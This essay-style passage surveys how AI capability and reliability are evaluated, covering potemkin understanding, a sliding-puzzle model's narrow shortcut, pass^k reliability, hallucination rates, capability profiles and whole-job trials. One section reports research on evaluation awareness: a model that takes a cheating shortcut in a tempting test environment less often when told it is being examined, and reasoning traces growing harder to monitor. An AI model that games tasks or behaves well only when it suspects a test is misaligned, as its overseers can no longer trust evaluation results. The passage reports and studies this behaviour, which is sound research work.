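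### Defining a concept and then using it

Exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls a minimal set of questions a keystone if no person who misunderstands the concept could answer them all correctly. A language model might have misunderstandings that no person has, and could then answer the keystone questions correctly without understanding the concept. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

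"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to recognise examples of each concept, write new ones, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the failure rates were 55% for recognising examples and 40% for each of the other two tasks.

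The 55% is twice the models' actual error rate on yes-or-no questions, which was about 28%. The researchers doubled it so that 100% would mean guessing. In a second experiment, models wrote questions about a concept, answered them and marked their own answers. The published rate of 62% is also doubled, and *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical blog post, halves it to 31%. Doubling is a fair way to compare a model with guesswork, but a reader could easily mistake 62% for the share of wrong answers.

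More seriously, the researchers gave no such test to people. They assume that anyone who can define a concept can use it, but teachers regularly meet students who can recite a definition but cannot apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to address this problem by also requiring several correct classifications before crediting a model with understanding, and found only modest improvement. However, their standard was ten further correct answers in a row, which someone who is right 90% of the time would meet only 35% of the time.

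All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Later work has also found a gap between stating knowledge and using it. In *CORE* (2025), models that got a mathematics exercise wrong could usually describe the concept involved accurately when asked. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared questions about what a character knows with questions that require using this, such as predicting what the character will do. On one benchmark, models did 21 to 72 percentage points worse at using the knowledge. On a second, the gap never exceeded 8.5 points, and on a third, one model was better at using the knowledge than stating it. Changes such as asking for step-by-step reasoning closed part of the gap. Its size evidently depends on the model, the task and the wording.

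### A model that fails the easiest puzzles

It is hard to know what a commercial model has trained on. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, avoided this by training a small model from scratch on a single task, solving the 15 puzzle. The puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. A conventional program solved a million random boards. Bhatia wrote each starting board as a string of 16 symbols, followed by the moves that solve it and a full stop. The model learned to predict the next symbol in these solutions, as a language model predicts the next word.

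Bhatia then tested the model on 3,000 boards it had never seen. It solved 2,998 of them, and in 2,996 cases it made exactly the same moves as the program it had learned from. Memorisation can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the model had seen only a million starting boards. Someone who knew only the score would conclude the model understood the puzzle.

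On a board one move from the solution, the model made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%. It failed because it was trained on random boards, which are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would most likely include none.

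Lack of practice alone does not explain the failure, though. Every solution in the training data passes through a board one move from the end, so the model gets that last move right in thousands of long solutions. Yet it fails when it starts from such a board. It apparently learned how to continue a solution from a scrambled start rather than which move suits which board. A test set of random boards could not have shown the difference, however large.

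Bhatia's experiment shows that a model can get near-perfect results on unseen problems with only a narrow skill. Trivial problems exposed this limit when the hardest ones did not, which suggests including easy problems when testing for a shortcut. The experiment doesn't show that large models have the same flaw, since they train on an enormous variety of tasks and this one trained on a single puzzle.

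Training on easy boards would presumably fix the model. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a post about models from early 2025, accepts that training would fix its own examples, which include a sliding puzzle, but argues that needing such training is the problem. If a model has to practise each simple task separately, it probably can't cope with new ones. That was a reasonable inference from those models. It is weaker now that their successors can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, though the invented physics suggests it still has some force.

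### What would count as understanding

People who accept all these results still disagree about whether any model understands anything. On one view, understanding is just the ability to respond correctly across a wide enough range of situations, including new ones. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks in invented languages to argue that language models form abstractions based on meaning rather than merely stringing likely words together. It also warns that many benchmarks don't clearly require such abstraction, so a model can score well without it.

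On a second view, the right answers must also come from the right internal process. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would pass any test of that length, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring a human-like process from human-like results. The paper challenges this inference about Centaur, a language model that learned from more than ten million decisions in psychological experiments and predicts people's choices well. Other language models given only a description of one experiment came close to Centaur's accuracy, so accurate prediction doesn't show that Centaur thinks as people do.

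That argument counts against treating Centaur as a model of the human mind, but a different process might still be understanding, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Case and Danger propose a standard that doesn't depend on human mechanisms. By this standard, to understand something is to compress it, as a physical law compresses many observations into one formula. Bhatia's model would do badly because it hadn't found the one short rule that covers both easy and hard boards.

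A third view is that no test could settle the matter. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and following written rules to answer Chinese messages. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them. Critics replied that the system of man and rules understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and still not understand. If Searle is right, his argument applies to every possible test result, so it gives no reason to trust one system less than another.

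For someone deciding whether to rely on a system, the first two views are more similar than they seem. The internal process matters to a user mainly because it determines how the system handles untested problems. Block's machine, for example, would fail as soon as the conversation ran past its stored replies. Whether moral understanding requires something more is a separate question.

### People take shortcuts too

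Defenders of AI often reply that people also rely on cues and half-remembered formulas. The marking experiment supports them, since the human markers missed a quarter of the faults. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, rejects this as an excuse. It argues that artificial general intelligence should combine the strengths of people and machines, and that there is no reason to accept arithmetic errors from a computer because people sometimes make them.

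People use shortcuts too, so a single shortcut doesn't prove that an AI system lacks understanding. But that gives users little reassurance. We know roughly where people go wrong, and we design exams, checklists and second signatures to catch those mistakes. A model whose shortcuts fail in other places can make mistakes that these checks miss, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

### Lacking an ability or failing to show it

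A low score can mislead as much as a high one. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring poorly on ARC-AGI-3, although it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the software around the model, which discarded the model's reasoning between moves. With settings that kept the reasoning and condensed long records, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The model had not changed, so it must already have been able to solve those levels.

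Outside help can also be too extensive to support that conclusion. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got unchanged models to score about 99% on the public games by using software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. OpenAI's settings only gave the model back its own reasoning, whereas this software supplies a method of investigation, and choosing such a method is part of what the test is meant to measure. The researchers also raised the score by using a stronger model or setting to rerun games that had gone badly, then keeping the better result.

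The type of mistake can help explain a failure. Haznitrama and colleagues used a test that involved searching boxes for hidden tokens. They separated failures to read the input, such as choosing a box that didn't exist, from failures of the ability under test, such as reopening a box that the model had already found empty. Weaker models made more mistakes of the first kind, and stronger models made more of the second. People struggled to remember which boxes they had opened, whereas models had a full record but failed to use it.

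### When to credit a system with general reasoning

Suppose a company wants to know whether a system can reason about supply contracts in general. It should start with private contracts written after the system's training data ended, so that the system can't have memorised them. The system's conclusions should stay the same when the names and layout change, but not when a one-word change shifts the risk to the buyer. The test set should include trivial and strange cases, such as a contract with nothing wrong in it, because a random sample of ordinary contracts may miss them, just as random boards missed the solved puzzle. The system should explain a clause, apply it, and find the fault in a bad argument for a correct reading. It should also succeed when evaluators repeat the test, and any failures should be on more demanding cases.

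Any one of these results could come from understanding or from a narrow shortcut. But if a system does well on all of them, a skill that explained every result would have to be so broad that calling it narrow would no longer help anyone predict a failure. Evaluators would then have good reason to credit the system with general reasoning about supply contracts, but not about tax law or scanned tables.

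By this standard, the evidence in mathematics is strong for finding proofs. Claude could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed, and the Lean check offers no cues to exploit. However, Alpöge also worked on the proof, so it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Claude. The evidence is weaker for judging other people's arguments, where even Fable 5 missed about one fault in six.

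## How reliably a system does what it can do

An AI system that reads a price table correctly today may misread the same table tomorrow, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A lawyer who can read one price table can be trusted with the next, but a company that wants an AI system's help with 500 contracts a year needs to know how often the system will succeed, as well as whether it can.

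### At least once or every time

Evaluators summarise repeated tries with two measures. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that all k tries succeed. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

With a single try, pass@k and pass^k both equal the model's success rate, p, but they diverge quickly as the number of tries, k, grows. A model that succeeds half the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent tries (pass@4) and a 6% chance of succeeding in all four (pass^4).

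Which measure matters depends on whether anyone can easily recognise a good answer. Lean automatically rejects faulty proofs, so a mathematician can let a model fail a thousand times and keep the one attempt that works. A company that sends out every draft needs all of them to be right. A legal rule that demands accuracy would have to specify which measure applies. This partly explains the contrast between famous proofs and miscounted mugs, since mathematicians can discard a system's failed attempts, while everyday users encounter them.

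The formulas fail when some questions are harder for a model than others. Suppose two models each average 90% on the same ten questions. The first always gets the same nine right and misses the tenth, so retrying doesn't help it, and it scores 90% on both pass@4 and pass^4. The second has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on each try. Retrying raises its pass@4 to almost 100%, but its pass^4, which requires all four tries to be correct, is only 66%.

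### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues designed their exam to measure the reliability floor, which is how often a system gets every attempt right when an easy task is repeated or slightly varied. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family consists of a seed question and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Evaluators also use such variations to test for understanding, but this exam uses them to check whether a system succeeds repeatedly. In one prompt, the system must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. Others require simple sums, or answers that follow an awkward formatting rule.

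The main measure is family pass^4. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, or 16 right answers in total. The researchers ran each prompt six times, without web search or code. The usual way to estimate pass^4 from six tries, from a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues, is to calculate the share of the 15 possible sets of four tries that contain no mistakes. If one of the six answers is wrong, 5 of the 15 sets have no mistakes, so the prompt scores 33%. If two are wrong, only one set has no mistakes, and the score is 7%.

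OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 18 models. It answered 97.8% of the prompts correctly on a single try and passed 92.4% of the families. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% on families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the lowest of the five on families, at 80.5%. Claude Fable 5.2, which led ARC-AGI-3 on the standard software, passed 73.7% of the families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

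The top five also scored 100% on family pass@4, the share of families a model solves at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two family measures the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

### What independent errors would predict

If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting four answers right in a row is 0.97^4, or about 88.5%. Its chance of getting 16 in a row, as a family requires, is 0.97^16, or about 61.4%. The leading models average 85.8%, far above 61.4%, so their errors must cluster in a minority of families. The same number of errors spread evenly would have affected many more families.

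As a rough estimate, if all the wrong answers (3% of the total) fell within the 14.2% of families that the models failed, about one answer in five would be wrong in those families (3 / 14.2) and none would be wrong elsewhere. The overall error rate of 3% would then describe none of the families. METR's results for GPT-5 on software tasks showed the same pattern.

Clustering affects how we should read the warnings that accompanied the exam. Faisal writes that even the best model fails nearly 8% of the time, but Astra failed nearly 8% of the families and only 2.2% of the individual answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with 96 to 98% accuracy can still fail most jobs that have many steps. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would fall below an even chance of finishing without a mistake at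 23 steps. When errors cluster, the kind of steps matters more than the number. A model may finish a 100-step job without a mistake if the job avoids its weak spots. If it gets a particular skill wrong one time in five, it has only about an even chance of finishing a job that needs that skill three times without a mistake.

Users can also ask several times and take the most common answer. For a question that a model gets right 80% of the time, the majority of five independent tries is right 94% of the time. But if the model gets a question right only 20% of the time, the majority is right 6% of the time, and agreement among its answers will make the wrong one look more trustworthy.

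### How the choice of questions affects the results

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from such a capable model. The exam's percentages therefore don't describe easy questions in general. Models will probably do better on the easy questions people ask in ordinary use, because most of those wouldn't have passed this filter.

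The filter may have influenced the ranking too. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so a question that only Gemini or Claude models tended to miss had more chances of being included than one that only OpenAI's models missed. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this would favour OpenAI, whose models had the two best single-try scores. The ranking is also imprecise. With 136 families, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about plus or minus five points.

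Despite its name, the exam is better evidence of where models fail than of how they compare with people. At least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, but their average on a single attempt was 90.8%, according to Faisal. The leading models scored higher. If the raters' errors were independent, they would get 16 right answers in a row only 21% of the time. Their errors presumably cluster as well, so the true figure would be higher, but these results don't show that people would pass more families than Astra.

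Visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models. Rojas reports that 31% were misjudgements of position, direction or path and 23% were miscounts. However, 316 of the 544 prompts contain a picture, so most errors would be visual even if the models were no worse at vision than at anything else. If all the other errors came from text-only prompts, the models were about twice as likely to answer a prompt wrongly when it contained a picture. The ratio is higher if some of those other errors also involved pictures.

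Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. Paying for longer reasoning would therefore probably not have helped the manager whose system misread a price table, but asking the customer for the prices as text might have.

### Whether a system knows when it doesn't know

An unreliable system is much easier to work with if it admits when it lacks an answer. AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with 3,000 factual questions that models must answer in their own words and without tools. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists two separate results from the test. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate covers only the questions it doesn't get right, and is the share of those on which it gave a false answer instead of declining:

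hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + declined).

Leading models' rates differed widely in autumn 2026. The firm's November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A model can have high accuracy and still guess often, because accuracy depends on what it knows and the hallucination rate on what it does when it doesn't know. Here are two invented models, each with 100 questions:

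| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong | 24 | 6 |
| Declined | 16 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 10% |
| Share of its answers that are right | 71% | 87% |

The bold model would score higher on accuracy because it answers more questions correctly, but it also makes four times as many false statements. Someone who can check the answers may prefer it, but someone who can't is better off with the cautious model, because the answers it does give are more often true.

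Ordinary marking encourages guessing, because a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score nothing. Artificial Analysis counters this in its overall index by giving accuracy on the test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. A model that gets half the questions right and declines the rest scores 10 of the 15 available points. If it guessed on the rest instead and was right a tenth of the time, it would gain half a point for accuracy and lose all five points for avoiding hallucination.

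The hallucination rate can mislead as well. A model that answers 95 questions correctly and three incorrectly, and declines two, also has a rate of 60%. Yet 97% of the answers it gives are correct, so buyers need to see both figures.

Of these four models, Astra had the best reliability score on Humanity's First Exam and the highest hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon was less reliable on the easy questions but guessed far less on the factual ones. A single "reliability" column in a capability profile would hide this difference. Repeating a question won't always expose a guess, since a model may give the same false answer every time.

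### Whether tested behaviour carries over into use

All these rates come from tests, and a system may act differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suspecting a test is unlikely to help a model count mugs, though the model might take more care. The concern is greater for conduct, such as whether a model obeys a warning or takes a forbidden shortcut, because the model may be able to act either way.

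In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared AI agents' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The agents had run into warnings, restrictions or obstacles in the middle of long tasks. All six models succeeded less often in the tests, though one might expect models to behave better when they think somebody is watching. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

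That pattern could have arisen because the test situations were harder than the real ones, so the researchers also changed what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective substantially raised their success, and telling them a false one lowered it. At least some of the gap may therefore come from models solving a different problem than the evaluators intended.

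A small experiment on a later model points towards the more familiar worry. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that describes its findings as very tentative, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. The figure fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

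This result comes from one artificial environment, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary work. It is also more consistent with the OpenAI study than it first appears, because the added line stated that Fable's behaviour was under examination, which comes close to giving the test's objective. In both cases, a model's belief about the test's purpose may have mattered more than its knowledge that it was being tested.

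Models may also suspect a test without any such hint. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes pre-release tests in which one model often considered that it might be under test. The OpenAI experiment shows that such a thought doesn't prove the model changed its behaviour. But it makes good results harder to interpret, because evaluators can't assume the model would have acted the same way with a real customer.

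Evaluators can check the reasoning text that a model writes as it works for signs that it suspects it is being tested. Monitoring systems check the same text for harmful plans, and AISI finds that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. If the text becomes less informative, a model might suspect a test without leaving any sign of it.

Developers can rely less on staged tests if they also observe real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits designed to provoke bad behaviour. A company that uses AI to draft contracts could do something similar on a small scale by mixing a few contracts with known answers into the system's ordinary work, without marking them as tests.

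## Judging whether an uneven system is fit for a task

A company that has a system's profile and reliability figures still has to combine several abilities into one verdict on whether to use the system, and the rule it chooses can determine that verdict. Suppose a task needs three abilities. An uneven system has levels of 6, 6 and 1 in them, and an even system has 4, 4 and 4.

| Rule | Uneven system (6, 6, 1) | Even system (4, 4, 4) | Better system |
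|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.33 | 4 | Uneven |
| Geometric mean | 3.30 | 4 | Even |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | Even |

The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is a form of compensatory scoring, in which a strength can offset a weakness. The minimum is weakest-link scoring, in which the lowest required ability determines the result. The geometric mean, here the cube root of 6 × 6 × 1, lies between the two because one low score pulls it down sharply, but not to the minimum.

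All three rules belong to one family, the power mean:

M = [(x₁^p + x₂^p + x₃^p) / 3]^(1/p).

The number p controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p nears 0, and approaches the minimum as p becomes very negative. The two systems tie when p is about 0.63, with the uneven system scoring higher above that value and the even one scoring higher below it. The right value of p depends on the task and can't be determined from the profiles.

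### When a strength can make up for a weakness

Prunty and colleagues give an example of each kind from human life. Someone who tends to forget what they meant to do can compensate by planning carefully. But someone with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive a car until they have learned the actions involved.

A system's strength can make up for a weakness when it offers another route to the same result. In the supply contract with the misread price table, a system with poor vision but a good knowledge of the trade might notice that €900 can't be the price of a bolt. But if two neighbouring rows both contain plausible prices, the system can't use its knowledge of law or trade to work out which price belongs to which part. Only the scan contains that information, so a system that can't read it will get the contract wrong, even if it writes the clauses well.

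Most jobs mix the two cases. One practical solution is to set a minimum for each essential ability and compare averages only among systems that meet every minimum. Employers do something similar when they require a driving licence and then hire whoever interviews best. A minimum of 3 would exclude the uneven system, whatever its average. It is hard to know which abilities are essential and how much of each is enough.

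### How the Cambridge study measured six systems

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, published a full procedure for matching AI systems to kinds of work. They measured the abilities of six systems, asked employees which abilities their work required, and combined the results.

The researchers started with 18 abilities from cognitive science and 22 existing benchmarks. Two language models used rubrics like ADeLe's to rate how much of each ability every test item required, from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped attention and remembering to carry out a plan because the two models' ratings did not agree on them. They merged some of the other 16 abilities that nearly always appeared together in the same items, since these are hard to measure separately. They ended up with 19,535 items and eight dimensions of ability.

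Their statistical model assumes that a system's chance of success on an item depends on its margins. A margin is the system's level c in a dimension minus the item's demand D, so m = c − D. Dimensions that the item doesn't require are left out. The model combines the K remaining margins with a formula called a soft minimum:

z = α − (1/τ) · log[(e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τm_K)) / K].

The chance of success is then 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The constant α makes all items easier or harder. The formula averages the margins as τ approaches 0 and moves toward the lowest margin as τ grows.

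Suppose an item requires level 3 in each of three abilities, and α is 0. The even system has a margin of 1 in each, so its chance of success is 73% for any τ. The uneven system has margins of 3, 3 and −2. Its chance of success is 79% if the margins are averaged, 29% if τ is 1, and 12% if only the lowest margin counts.

To measure a real system, the researchers used the model to estimate which levels would best explain the system's right and wrong answers. They first tried this on 20 simulated systems whose levels they knew. When the model averaged the margins, the correlation between true and estimated levels was 0.79 across the eight dimensions and 0.61 in the worst one. With τ = 1, these figures rose to 0.84 and 0.76, so the researchers chose that value.

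The study set τ = 1 because this made the abilities easier to tell apart, not because there was evidence that real systems fail in this way. It also used the same formula to simulate the answers and to interpret them, so it shows that the method works if the formula is right but doesn't test the formula itself.

The simulation also showed that the overall level of a profile is harder to measure than its shape. When each system had its own α, the method recovered the shape well (a correlation of 0.92) but hardly recovered the level (0.12), because raising every ability and lowering α by the same amount leaves the predicted answers unchanged. Giving all the systems a single shared α raised the correlation for level to 0.98, but each system's level is then only relative to the others in the analysis, as in item response theory.

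### What the profiles looked like

The six real systems were three Google models and three OpenAI models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average level.

| Dimension | What it covers | Average of six systems | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | Facts and information | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Social cognition | Other people's beliefs and feelings | 4.08 | 4.79 |
| Language | Communicating in words | 4.02 | 5.03 |
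| Information integration and control | Combining and handling relevant information | 3.70 | 4.90 |
| Episodic memory | Previous events | 3.23 | 2.67 |
| Action planning and simulation | Working out sequences of actions | 1.99 | 4.25 |
| Instrumental reasoning | How objects and actions bring about results | 1.22 | 1.44 |
| Object permanence | Things still exist when out of sight | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The systems were strong in knowledge, language and social cognition, and weak in instrumental reasoning and object permanence. Their profiles had similar shapes, and the gaps between dimensions were larger than the gaps between systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out mainly in planning, where the next best system reached only 2.37.

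The rows are less precisely comparable than the numbers make them look. Prunty and colleagues defined the levels separately for each ability and do not claim that level 4 in one equals level 4 in another. No item in the battery reached level 5 in any dimension, so a level of about 6 for semantic memory is beyond what the items tested directly. The plain success rates differ less than the levels do. The systems got 46% of the items involving object permanence right, compared with 59% for semantic memory and 65% for social cognition. None of the six systems is among today's leading models, so the table is better evidence about the method than about current AI.

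### Turning a profile into a suitability score

For the other half of the comparison, the researchers used questionnaires from 410 employees in six kinds of job, from warehouse work to programming. Each employee picked their five most important work activities from a list of 18 that included problem solving, checking and admin. For each activity, they designed an imaginary "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among five abilities they chose. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and remembering how to do things received the most points for nearly every activity.

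The average points became weights w, which add up to 1. A system's suitability for an activity is a weighted power mean of its abilities:

S = (Σ w · θ^p)^(1/p), where θ = e^c.

Prunty and colleagues set p to 0, which makes S a geometric mean. A geometric mean favoured the even system in the first table, but here it would favour the uneven one. This is because θ is e^c, so the geometric mean of θ corresponds to the ordinary average of the levels c. If 6, 6, 1 and 4, 4, 4 were levels on the study's scale, with equal weights, the uneven system would average 4.33 and the even system 4. Any p below about −0.11 would reverse the result. A buyer therefore needs to know both the rule and the scale the abilities are on.

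The two halves of the method also don't match. The soft minimum with τ = 1 is equivalent to a power mean with p = −1, so weak abilities count for more when the researchers explain test results than when they judge suitability for work. They defend the difference by saying that p reflects a preference about deployment and is not a measured quantity. A company can choose how cautious to be, but whether good drafting can make up for a misread price depends on the contract, not on the company's preference.

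In this study, p made little difference to which system came first. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and of the values tried between −2 and 2, only p = 2 changed that, and only for admin. This is reassuring about these six systems, but it doesn't show that the choice of rule is generally unimportant. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at or near the top in most dimensions, and a system that matches or beats its rivals in every dimension will come first under any of these rules. The choice matters when each candidate is better at something different.

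The weights may be a bigger problem than p. Employees seldom chose object permanence, and Prunty and colleagues suspect this is because people use it without noticing. If the uneven system's weak ability got a weight of only 5%, with the other two sharing the rest, the system's geometric mean in the first table would rise from 3.30 to 5.49, even if the task were impossible without that ability. Asking workers what their job requires is likely to miss the abilities that people take for granted and AI systems may lack.

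Prunty and colleagues say their scores are comparative. The scores show which of the six systems best suits an activity, but there is no pass mark, so the best system for checking documents might still be a bad checker. The weights measure how important an ability is, not how much of it the work requires. No one compared the scores with how the systems performed in real jobs. The researchers recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot, much as an employer might follow an aptitude test with a probationary period.

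### Trying the whole job

The alternative is to give the system the job and see whether the result is good enough. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Remote Labor Index* with 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. The projects included architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Half had taken the professional at least 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

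Each AI agent received the client's brief and files. Three people then compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. Across all the agents, about 46% of deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, and some fell into more than one category. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

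A client who can't open the file will reject the project, however good the design. If the brief asks for a logo and a short report, a strong logo may make up for a slightly dull report. Judging the finished job accounts for both cases, so nobody has to choose p or guess which abilities are indispensable. It also exposes weaknesses that nobody had listed.

Scores have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the new model had reached 41.3% by November, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%). A company that tried agents on such work in 2025 and rejected them now has good reason to try again.

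But the 41.3% is an average over many kinds of project, so a client can't tell from it whether the system can do the next one. The client can't judge by the length of the job either, because the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success did not fall as the time professionals needed rose. METR's time horizons therefore don't apply to this mix of work. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which can be quick for a skilled professional.

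Unlike a pass rate alone, an accurate profile can predict results on a job that nobody has tried and explain failures. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when checking meant looking, listening or interacting. Knowing this helps a developer decide what to improve. The pass rate also covers only the work in the trial, and the index leaves out tutoring, project management and other jobs that involve dealing with clients or colleagues.

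Trials are also expensive, because people have to judge the results. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched the human one. The judge then passed 17.9% of the projects by a newer model, GPT-5.5, although people passed only 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it might help draw up a shortlist. But a company that used it to decide whether work was acceptable would have been badly misled.

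Even a good trial on other people's jobs can't replace a trial on one's own. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two were at the top of its own index of general capability. This is one employer with one standard, but it illustrates that a model with a high general score can still be far from fit for a particular job.

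### Testing the model or the whole system

A trial of a job tests the set-up around the language model as well as the model itself. For its 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent kept revising until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The original tests used a different set-up, so the rise since October 2025 can't be attributed entirely to better models.

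The same model can score differently depending on the tools it is given. In the original tests, GPT-5 passed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it could also operate a graphical desktop. The difference is only about two projects, so it is weak evidence that one set-up was better. It does show that a score for GPT-5 is incomplete without a description of the tools it used.

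Morris and colleagues suggest measuring both the model and the whole system, and comparing the ability profile found in tests with the one users experience. If a model does well in tests but users find it poor at the same thing, they may not know how to instruct it, and better instructions would help. The test tasks may also be unlike the users' own, in which case only a better test would help.

Adding a tool can reverse a judgment about a model. If a tool raised the uneven system's third ability from 1 to 5, the system's profile would be 6, 6 and 5, and it would beat the even system under every rule in the first table. Prunty and colleagues mention a program that keeps track of things in the background, which in effect supplies object permanence. For the supply contract, the system's poor vision would no longer matter if the customer sent a spreadsheet instead of a scan.

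This works only if the helper doesn't share the weakness. The critic agent made up for the first agent's poor judgement of its own work, and the Center for AI Safety says it improved results. But an AI critic may miss the same flaws that the worker misses. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open and inspect the 3D file to discover this, which requires software skills that are among those agents most lack.

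A person can cover the weak ability too, but this takes time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck there. Reading everything their Claude agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week, so staff build tools to monitor the agents instead. If a system is fit for use only when somebody reads all its work, the company must make sure somebody has time to do so. Finding time is much easier for a narrower job, such as entering the prices from scanned tables.

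### When the lower-scoring system is safer

Whether a narrow check is enough depends on how predictable the failures are. Suppose a company needs 500 contracts a year and is choosing between two systems. The first gets all 50 contracts with scanned prices wrong and all the others right, so it scores 90%. The second scores 96%, but the 20 contracts it gets wrong could be any of the 500.

With the scan-blind system, the company can give the 50 scanned contracts to a lawyer. If each takes four hours to draft, this takes 200 hours a year, and none of the system's errors reach a customer. With the erratic system, the company must either check all 500 contracts, which takes 500 hours at one hour each, or accept 20 bad ones, which would cost €800,000 at €40,000 per error. Checking would take less time than drafting the scanned contracts only if each check took under 24 minutes, and the checker would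 also have to catch every mistake.

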